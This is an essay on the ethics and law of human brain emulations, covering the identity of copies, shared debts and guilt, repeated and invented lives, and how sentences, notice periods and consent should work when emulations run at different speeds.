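Ben's copy has a run age of zero but remembers 31 years. People who disagree about whether he is Ben often start from a thought experiment in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*. A traveller steps into a machine and presses a button. The machine records the exact state of every cell, destroys the traveller's brain and body, and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica who remembers pressing the button.

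The 2020 survey included questions for philosophers about this machine and about emulation. About 1,000 of them answered whether someone survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains, in the hope of reviving them later, whether emulation would be genuine revival, with continuity of experience.

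| | Survival or revival | Death or not revival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, on a machine that rebuilds the body from new matter | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Philosophers, on emulation | 27% | 54% | 18% |
| Biostasis practitioners, on emulation | 73% | 23% | 5% |

Each figure includes people who only leaned towards an answer. Among the practitioners, 13 mostly or fully expected emulation to be revival and 3 leaned that way. Another 4 mostly or fully expected it not to be, and 1 leaned against it. McKenzie and colleagues warn that their sample is small and probably optimistic. People who think emulation is death also have less reason to go into the field.

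The philosophers were more pessimistic about emulation than about the machine, even though both destroy the original brain. Some probably doubt that a computer could be conscious, or think that survival requires a living body. Ben cannot settle the matter by saying he survived because, as one practitioner pointed out, a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would still be enthusiastic.

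Neither survey asked about two copies running at once. Parfit considered such a case, in which surgeons put the two halves of one person's brain into two bodies. The original person cannot be both of the resulting people, because they are different people, and there is no good reason to pick one over the other. Parfit concludes that he is neither. But because "two does not equal zero," as *Replication Ethics* (Kent 2019) quotes him, Parfit thinks dividing is still about as good as ordinary survival.

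In another case, Parfit (1987) imagines meeting his replica and learning that he himself is about to die. The replica will look after his children and write the book he had planned. Parfit holds that what matters is the connection of memory and character between them, which exists whether or not they are the same person.

Ben's copy should be able to sign a contract, whether or not he is Ben and whatever event the law counts as his birth, because he understands the contract exactly as well as Ben does. Identity matters more when we share out something scarce according to how much life people have already had. If the copy is Ben, he has had 31 years, but if he is somebody else, those years belonged to another man and he could claim the priority we would give to a newborn. On Parfit's view, that claim is weak, because the copy is connected to those years in every way that matters.

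### Ben's debts and crimes

Suppose Ben owed a bank £10,000 when his operators copied him. If each Ben owed the full amount separately, the bank would collect twice what it was owed. If the copy owed nothing, Ben could escape any debt by copying himself and deleting the version that owed it. A sensible rule would let the bank collect £10,000 once, from either of them. Both Bens could keep some other commitments, such as a promise to visit his sister every Sunday, although she may want only one of them to come.

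Guilt is harder to share. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines someone who murders an old woman for cutting in line at a grocery store. The murderer later reforms. An accident then separates the two halves of the murderer's brain, and surgeons transplant each half into a cloned body. Either half alone would have been enough for the murderer to survive.

If only the left half had survived, the resulting person would have deserved some punishment *X*. Someone else's existence surely cannot change what that person deserves, so they deserve *X* even if the right half survives too. By the same reasoning, the person with the right half also deserves *X*, for a total of 2*X*. But it seems absurd that dividing somebody could double the punishment deserved for one murder. Anyone who believes in deserved punishment has to reject at least one of these steps.

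If Ben had committed a crime before his operators made a million copies, the same argument would multiply the punishment by a million. We could avoid this by saying that only the original criminal can deserve punishment and that no copy is the original, but then a criminal could escape guilt by copying himself and deleting the original. Multiplying the punishment is much easier to accept if we punish people for the kind of person they are and what they remember choosing than if each crime calls for exactly one punishment.

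*Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) suggests a position between these extremes, in which people can be liable, complicit or open to criticism for an act even if a different agent was directly responsible for it. Ben's copy might therefore have to return the stolen money and apologise, even if we decide that the copy did not commit the theft.

The passage of time could weaken his guilt. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) distinguishes two relations between the earlier and later parts of a life. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a particular day, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is an unbroken chain of such links. You may remember nothing of a childhood day, but you are continuous with it if on every day since, you remembered the day before. Parfit argues that when few direct links remain, people deserve less punishment for an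 act and old commitments bind them less.

Such links presumably fade with experienced time. A copy of Ben that ran at *k* = 100 for ten clock years would have lived through 1,000 more years, and might have little in common with the man who committed the crime. Fifty years in storage would not weaken the links, so Ben would be as guilty when restarted as on the day of his scan. *D. Parfit’s Reductionism’s Challenges to Criminal Law Theories* argues that the main theories of criminal law could accept that identity comes in degrees without giving up their core principles.

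### Living the same life again

Once engineers have scanned someone, running that person's life again is cheaper than scanning somebody else. Kent asks whether it would be as valuable as running a different person's life. He imagines several 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. We can emulate one of them, Alice, *N* times, or *N* different people once each. Every run takes place in a sealed virtual world and affects no one outside it, and all of Alice's runs are identical.

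If each life has value *V* and we add the values up, *N* runs of Alice and *N* different lives are both worth *N* × *V*, and we should choose the runs of Alice because they cost less. Kent considers two views that reject this. On the first, replication futility, running Alice's life again adds nothing, so the total is *V*. On the weaker view, replication inferiority, *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives but may be worth more than one run.

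Someone who thinks that experience depends only on information processing has a reason to accept futility, because the repeats might all amount to one set of experiences. Kent points out that even counting the runs is hard, because we could describe one run as two by thinking of each wire in the computer as two thinner wires side by side.

Kent also asks what happens if one run has a tiny glitch, such as a single point in Alice's vision briefly being the wrong shade. It would be strange if so small a difference made the extra run fully valuable. But if nearly identical lives add little, we need to know how similar two lives must be before the second counts for less. We might then have to ask the same question about two worker ants, or even about two people with very similar lives.

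Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion different people would be better than a billion identical Alices. One explanation he offers is that running only Alice would be unfair because it gives everything to one person. That would justify choosing different people even if a repeated life has value. The idea that repeating an identical experience adds nothing is also much less attractive for pain. It would mean that an operator who had tortured Alice once could run the same torture a thousand more times without making anything worse.

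Ben and his copy soon meet different people and their lives diverge, so these arguments stop applying to them. But repetition does affect how we should count experienced age. Suppose a laboratory saves Ana at age 10, then runs her from that same saved file ten times, for one experienced year each time. The computer's log would record ten years of running, but no version of Ana would ever be older than 11. Her experienced age should therefore include only the years that led up to her present state.

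### Invented histories

Dan is a mature mind with a false past, but a laboratory could also give a false past to a child. Suppose it wants an adult worker on the day of Ana's scan, so it adds ten years of invented memories, including an 18th birthday and a first job, and changes the date of birth on her record. These changes do not prune her synapses or take her through puberty, so she is still developmentally 10. She should have a child's protections, and her agreement to something is not an adult's consent.

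The invented memories could make her less safe. She would be confident that she could look after herself, and she would give an adult's answers to an official who asked about her life, but neither her story nor her record would be evidence of maturity.

Remembering practice is also different from having practised. Henry Molaison gained a skill without remembering the practice. Conversely, Ana could clearly remember 3,650 piano lessons and still play like a beginner. Her judgement might be similarly untrained, so that she remembers resisting her friends' bad ideas a hundred times but gives in to the first real one.

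Engineers might one day be able to write into Ana's mind every change that ten years of growth and practice would have made. She would then have an adult's abilities at once, as Dan does, and it would be wrong to deny her an adult's freedoms just because she had gained those abilities quickly. But her beliefs about the world would be only as reliable as the people who wrote her memories. Somebody who has had ten real jobs has had a chance to learn that some employers cheat. An employer who wrote Ana's memories could make her remember ten honest bosses, so that she saw no reason to read her contract.

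Real years also contain experiences that matter in themselves. If Ana remembers a happy decade that never happened, she may enjoy the memory now, but she has not had ten happy years. Her experienced age is still 10, and she should not lose priority for scarce computer time because of a life she never had. The friends she remembers from those years do not exist either. If she learns this, she may grieve for them, and the laboratory that invented them would be responsible for her grief.

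## Prison sentences, deadlines and control over running speed

Many legal rules depend on how long something lasts, as with a four-year prison sentence for fraud or a landlord's 30 days' notice to a tenant. An emulation could experience the same period as centuries or minutes, depending on its running speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an emulation sentenced to four years in prison should serve them in clock time or experienced time, and they leave the question open.

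Suppose Ben now lives at *k* = 1,000 among friends who run at the same speed. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that emulations would typically run about that fast. Ben commits fraud, and a court gives him four years. He will experience 4,000 years in prison if those are clock years, but he will be free in about 35 clock hours if they are experienced years. The court could also slow him down while he serves the sentence.

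| Ben's sentence | Clock time | Time Ben experiences | Time his friends experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clock years at *k* = 1,000 | 4 years | 4,000 years | 4,000 years |
| Four experienced years at *k* = 1,000 | 35 hours | 4 years | 4 years |
| Four clock years, slowed to *k* = 1 | 4 years | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| Four clock years, slowed to *k* = 1/1,000 | 4 years | 35 hours | 4,000 years |

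### What the sentence is for

If the court wants to give Ben what he deserves, what he loses should be in proportion to his crime. Four thousand years of confinement is far out of proportion to a fraud, so experienced time looks like the better measure. But prisoners also miss what happens in other people's lives while they are confined. Ben's friends live through four years while he serves four experienced years, so he misses about as much of their lives as a human prisoner would. But if he has a biological wife and children, he is away from them for only a day or two. Similarly, Sandberg writes in a comment on Davies's *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014) that banning someone from the internet might have been a reasonable parole condition in the 1980s, but now cuts a person off from too much of ordinary life.

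Deterrence is also a reason to measure sentences in experienced time. A fast emulation tempted to commit fraud would presumably dread four experienced years about as much as a human dreads four years. The threat of 4,000 years might deter more people, but that would not justify such a disproportionate sentence, just as deterrence would not justify life imprisonment for illegal parking. Humans may think a 35-hour sentence is trivial, but it should not tempt them to commit fraud, because they would serve their own four years at *k* = 1.

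Rehabilitation takes experienced time too, since Ben has to learn and change. Four experienced years would be long enough for the usual courses and therapy if his teachers ran at his speed. With biological teachers, a one-hour lesson would last six weeks for him. A sentence of 4,000 experienced years would probably leave him less fit for life outside prison. If Hanson is right that minds become inflexible after a few centuries, Ben would come out unable to cope with anything new.

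Protecting the public is different because it depends on how much time passes for the people Ben might cheat. If they are biological, 35 hours in prison protects them for only those 35 hours. If they run at *k* = 1,000, it protects them for four of their own years. Slowing Ben to *k* = 1/1,000 would keep him away from biological victims for four years, while he would experience only 35 hours in prison. But by the time he was released, his friends running at *k* = 1,000 would have lived 4,000 years without him.

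A court could therefore sentence Ben to four experienced years in prison and then ban him from handling biological customers' money for four clock years. The ban would last 4,000 years for him, but it would affect him little if nearly everyone he deals with is a fast emulation.

The wait for a trial could be worse than the sentence. If a human court takes six months to hear the case, Ben experiences 500 years as an accused man. The court could pause him until the hearing, but he would then lose five centuries with his friends before anyone had found him guilty.

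### Roache's thousand-year sentence

Ben always runs fast, but a state might speed someone up only for the length of a prison sentence. This idea caused a public row in 2014. The philosopher Rebecca Roache had described it in *Enhanced punishment*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog in August 2013. An English court had just sentenced the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had abused and murdered, to at least 30 years in prison. Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" and listed technologies that might make such sentences more severe, including longer lifespans, robot guards and mind uploading. An uploaded offender running a million times faster than normal could serve a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours. This would cost taxpayers much less than keeping a biological prisoner alive for that long, and a few more hours would allow centuries of rehabilitation.

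Roache doubted that anyone could ever use uploading in this way. The state would have to be sure that scanning moved the offender into the computer, because if scanning only made a copy, the copy would serve the sentence instead of the offender.

Newspapers picked up the idea after Roache discussed it in *Aeon* magazine, and many readers thought she wanted to torture prisoners. She replied in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of the methods. She was interested in a problem for retributivists, who think that a punishment should be proportional to the crime. The law forbids inhumane punishments, so the worst crimes may never be punished proportionally. If technology could make sentences harsher without making them inhumane, a pure retributivist might have to support its use. Roache (2014) says in *More cyborg justice* that her first impression was that they would, but she is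 not a pure retributivist herself.

She thinks any system of punishment must centre on what people deserve. Otherwise, she argues, a state could frame innocent people to deter others, or lock up maltreated children because they were likely to offend later. She would also welcome a humane punishment that took very little time, if one were possible, because she finds it horrifying that people who enter prison young may never leave alive.

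Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, accused Roache of advocating the punishments while pretending only to analyse them, and complained that she raised no ethical objections. His criticism goes too far, since she ends the post by saying that what counts as humane is debatable. But she also asks how to make sure that such offenders are "sufficiently punished", and offers technology as an answer, so readers were not entirely to blame for the misunderstanding. Roache later accepted that the post was more emotional than her usual writing.

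The idea itself faces stronger objections. David Wallace commented on the original post that Britain could already make prison worse with whips and starvation diets, but doesn't because it is wrong for the state to cause so much suffering. If that is the reason, a new way of causing such suffering is no better. Roache replied that some punishments may be harsher than today's harshest sentences without being inhumane, and that technology might let the state use them. Davies thinks a thousand years of hard labour in a virtual world would do enough psychological damage to count as torture.

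Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, argued that extra years in prison may benefit prisoners, since most of those serving life would rather be alive than dead. To make the extra years a punishment, the state would have to make them not worth living, which looks like torture. This dilemma is especially hard to escape when the prisoner serves 1,000 years in an afternoon, because the sentence takes almost no time away from their life outside. But even a prisoner who found every year bearable might have forgotten everyone they loved by the time they were released, which would be a serious loss.

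Roache herself gives a reason to doubt that more years can make up for milder treatment. She thinks nobody would choose Daniel's fate over his murderers' 30 years in prison, although he suffered for much less time. If she is right, judges can't measure a punishment's severity simply by multiplying how bad each day is by the number of days.

Speeding up a sentence could also make it more lenient. If Ben still lived at *k* = 1, the state could run him at *k* = 1,000 for 35 hours, and he would get four years of therapy without losing his job or his marriage. Sandberg, who worked with Roache on the subject, finds retribution a less plausible reason for punishment than rehabilitation or protecting the public, and points out that extra suffering helps with neither of those.

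### Notice periods and other deadlines

Suppose a company gives an emulation 30 days' notice that it will stop running it. At *k* = 1,000, the emulation will experience those 30 days as about 82 years. At *k* = 1/1,000, it will experience them as 43 minutes, which is too short to find another company to run it.

Measuring the notice in experienced time would help the slow emulation but could harm the fast one. At *k* = 1,000, 30 experienced days take 43 minutes by the clock, and a biological lawyer might not even return a call in that time. Emulations need experienced time to think and clock time to deal with slower people, so the law could set a minimum for each. If the minimums are *E* experienced days and *C* clock days, then

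notice in clock days = the larger of *C* and *E*/*k*

With *E* = 30 and *C* = 7, an emulation at *k* = 1,000 gets one week of clock time, which it experiences as 19 years. At *k* = 1/1,000, the formula gives 30,000 clock days, or 82 years, and no company would agree to that. But the company could shorten the wait by running the emulation at *k* = 1 for its last 30 days, which would cost about a thousand times as much as a month at its usual speed.

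Limitation periods, which limit how long someone has to sue, have to be fair to both sides. In England people usually have six years to sue over a broken contract. Clara, who runs at *k* = 1/100, would experience those six years as 22 days. If the law gave her six experienced years instead, the other party would have to keep records for 600 clock years, and every biological witness would be dead. So the two sides need a common clock, and Clara needs either a way to run faster or a representative to watch for deadlines.

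The deadline for an emulation to sue should have an exception if the defendant controls her computer, because the defendant could pause her until the deadline passed. English law already delays the start of the limitation period for claimants who lack mental capacity when their claim arises. Lawmakers could similarly exclude any time when the defendant kept the claimant slow or paused.

People who run at the same speed could sensibly agree to use experienced time as their common clock, as long as nobody slower depended on the result. If Ben and a friend both live at *k* = 1,000, a six-year limit on lawsuits measured by ordinary clocks would leave each of them open to being sued for 6,000 years of experienced time.

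Loans need a common clock too. If Clara borrows £1,000 at 5% a year and repays it after one experienced year, 100 clock years have passed and she owes

£1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ £131,500

The lender has gone without the money for a century, so the charge may be fair, but Clara should see that figure before she signs. A limit on the length of an employment contract should be measured in the worker's experienced time, because it exists to stop people from signing away too much of their lives. A contract lasting five calendar years would bind Ben for 5,000 experienced years.

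Running faster also gives one side an advantage during negotiations. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson argues that the more important a negotiation is, the more an emulation gains by running faster than the others, and he expects senior managers to run fastest. In an hour of bargaining, Ben experiences six weeks in which to plan his replies, while Clara experiences 36 seconds. Even a 14-day right to cancel would give her less than three and a half hours of experienced time to reconsider. The law could require both sides to negotiate at the same speed, or count the cancellation period in the slower party's experienced time.

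### A right to real-time interaction

Several of these remedies assume that an emulation can change its speed when it needs to. Sandberg argues that it should have a right to real-time interaction. People exercise most human rights by dealing with other people and with institutions, and a very different speed makes this difficult or impossible. Clara would experience a six-hour court hearing as less than four minutes. A very fast emulation would see biological people barely moving and would wait a long time for signals from far away. Sandberg adds that emulations may also need a right to communicate with the world outside their simulation, because events there can affect them much more than they can affect the outside world.

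Hanson replies in *Random Rights Are Bad* that such a right could do harm. He compares it to a law requiring every food truck to provide waiters and tablecloths, which would force the trucks to close instead of giving diners better meals. Running an emulation costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so if a month at *k* = 1 costs £1,000, a month at *k* = 1/1,000 costs about £1. Requiring *k* = 1 for everyone would raise the cost of that slower month a thousandfold, and many emulations who could have afforded to run slowly might not be run at all.

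At very low speeds, cost stops falling in proportion to speed, because a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's middle estimate that slowing down stops saving much money at around one ten-billionth of human speed. At *k* = 1/1,000, memory therefore adds almost nothing to the cost, and Hanson's factor of a thousand still applies.

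But Sandberg asks for access to real-time interaction, which does not require running at *k* = 1 all the time. A month has about 730 hours. An emulation that spends all of them at *k* = 1/1,000 uses as much computing as 0.73 hours at *k* = 1. Spending one of those hours at *k* = 1 raises the total to about 1.73. A right to one real-time hour a month would therefore multiply computing use by about 2.4, whereas running at *k* = 1 all the time would multiply it by 1,000. The smaller increase would still be too much for some emulations, but it is a much weaker reason to reject the right.

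Readers of Hanson's post also objected that people can waive a right. Someone with a right not to be forced to live in a remote place can still choose to move there, and a slow emulation could give up its real-time hours to save money. Hanson accepts that there are good reasons to stop anyone from forcing emulations into lives they did not choose. A right that emulations can waive would protect them from this and still let them choose the cheaper option. But it would give them little protection if every company refused to run an emulation that had not waived it. Lawmakers could prevent this by letting emulations withdraw a waiver later, or by guaranteeing a few real-time hours a year that no emulation can waive.

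### Slowing, pausing and consent

George Dvorsky, writing for Gizmodo, proposed giving emulations a right not to be shut down against their will. Pausing an emulation causes no pain and leaves its memories intact, but it might wake to find its friends gone and its skills out of date. A ban on pausing would also have to cover slowing. Otherwise, an operator could evade the ban by running the emulation at a billionth of human speed, so that one second of its experience would take about 32 years.

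Speeding someone up can be just as harmful. If an operator raised Ben from *k* = 1 to *k* = 1,000 and left him alone for eight hours, he would experience eleven months of solitary confinement. An emulation in a virtual room might not notice the change, so it would need a reliable outside clock as well as a right to refuse speed changes.

An operator might have to pause an emulation without asking, much as doctors sedate a patient in an emergency, if a faulty model left Ben in agony and unable to answer questions. But a pause that begins as treatment could become an easy way to get rid of him. Live Science reports that Sandberg is unsure whether scientists could store a damaged emulation while they tried to make a better version, and BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand "to be run from time to time". A paused emulation can't make that demand, so somebody else would have to review its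 case on fixed calendar dates.

Consent given at one speed does not automatically cover another. If Ben agrees at *k* = 1 to test a virtual world for a month, he expects 30 days of work. An operator who ran him at *k* = 1,000 for a clock month would make him work for about 83 years of his own time, which he never agreed to. The agreement should state both the clock time and the highest and lowest speeds.

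Ben also has to be able to change his mind. At *k* = 1,000, if a human supervisor takes an hour to read his message, he waits six weeks, so he would need a way to stop the work himself. At *k* = 1/1,000, he could be too slow to object, because a ten-minute software change lasts 0.6 seconds for him. Before making a change that he might refuse, the operator should bring him up to *k* = 1 and ask. Ben can't withdraw his consent to a pause once it begins, so he would have to settle in advance when the operator must wake him, and perhaps name someone who could order it sooner.

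### Competing protectors

An operator who can slow or pause Ben has enormous power over him, and rules will protect him only if someone enforces them. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) starts from a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as a matter of degree, so someone is less vulnerable if the thing matters less, if more people can supply it, or if the supplier has less freedom to refuse.

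Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry an indestructible implant that lets Balthasar alter its personality or kill it at the press of a button. He thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone always acted justly, but not if everyone were cruel. In the real world, the answer depends on what stops Balthasar from abusing his power, and the same goes for scientists who create emulations.

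A government agency could license and inspect the operators as a safeguard, but Chomanski objects that its officials would be as selfish and ignorant as anyone else. He cites studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being, and notes the lack of good evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. He makes the same objection to Sandberg's proposal that emulations should own the hardware they run on, because someone would still have to enforce their ownership.

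Chomanski would rather have agencies compete to protect emulations. Emulations would pay an agency out of their earnings and leave it if it served them badly. Agencies would then have a selfish reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each one would be a possible customer. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

His evidence shows that single overseers often disappoint, but he offers no comparable evidence that competing agencies would do better. He calls his proposals schematic. They would help with some abuses of speed. If Ben's operator kept running him faster than he had agreed, Ben could move to a rival, but only if his agency worked at his speed. If the agency took one clock day to respond, Ben would experience a wait of almost three years.

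Competition between agencies works much less well for an emulation that is slow or paused. At *k* = 1/1,000, an experienced day spent comparing agencies takes 2.7 clock years, and a paused emulation can't compare them at all. An operator could stop customers from leaving by slowing them down. The emulations that most need protection could also be the least able to afford it, because slow emulations would earn less per clock month, while an agency would have to pay any biological staff by clock time.

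Chomanski suggests that people could hire an agency before their scan to check on their emulation, if the emulation will be the same person. Ben's agency could require a message from him every clock day and send an inspector if none arrived. For emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could protect a paused human emulation that had no agency. Both arrangements need courts that can make an operator restart an emulation. Chomanski also admits he does not know how to stop governments from attracting business by weakening their definition of abuse. For example, a government that wanted more data centres might decide that pausing someone harms nobody.

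Even a successful move might not free Ben from his old operator. Moving him means copying his file to another company's computer, and the old operator could secretly keep the original. After Ben woke up under the new agency's protection, the operator could still run, at any speed, a copy of him that remembered asking to leave.
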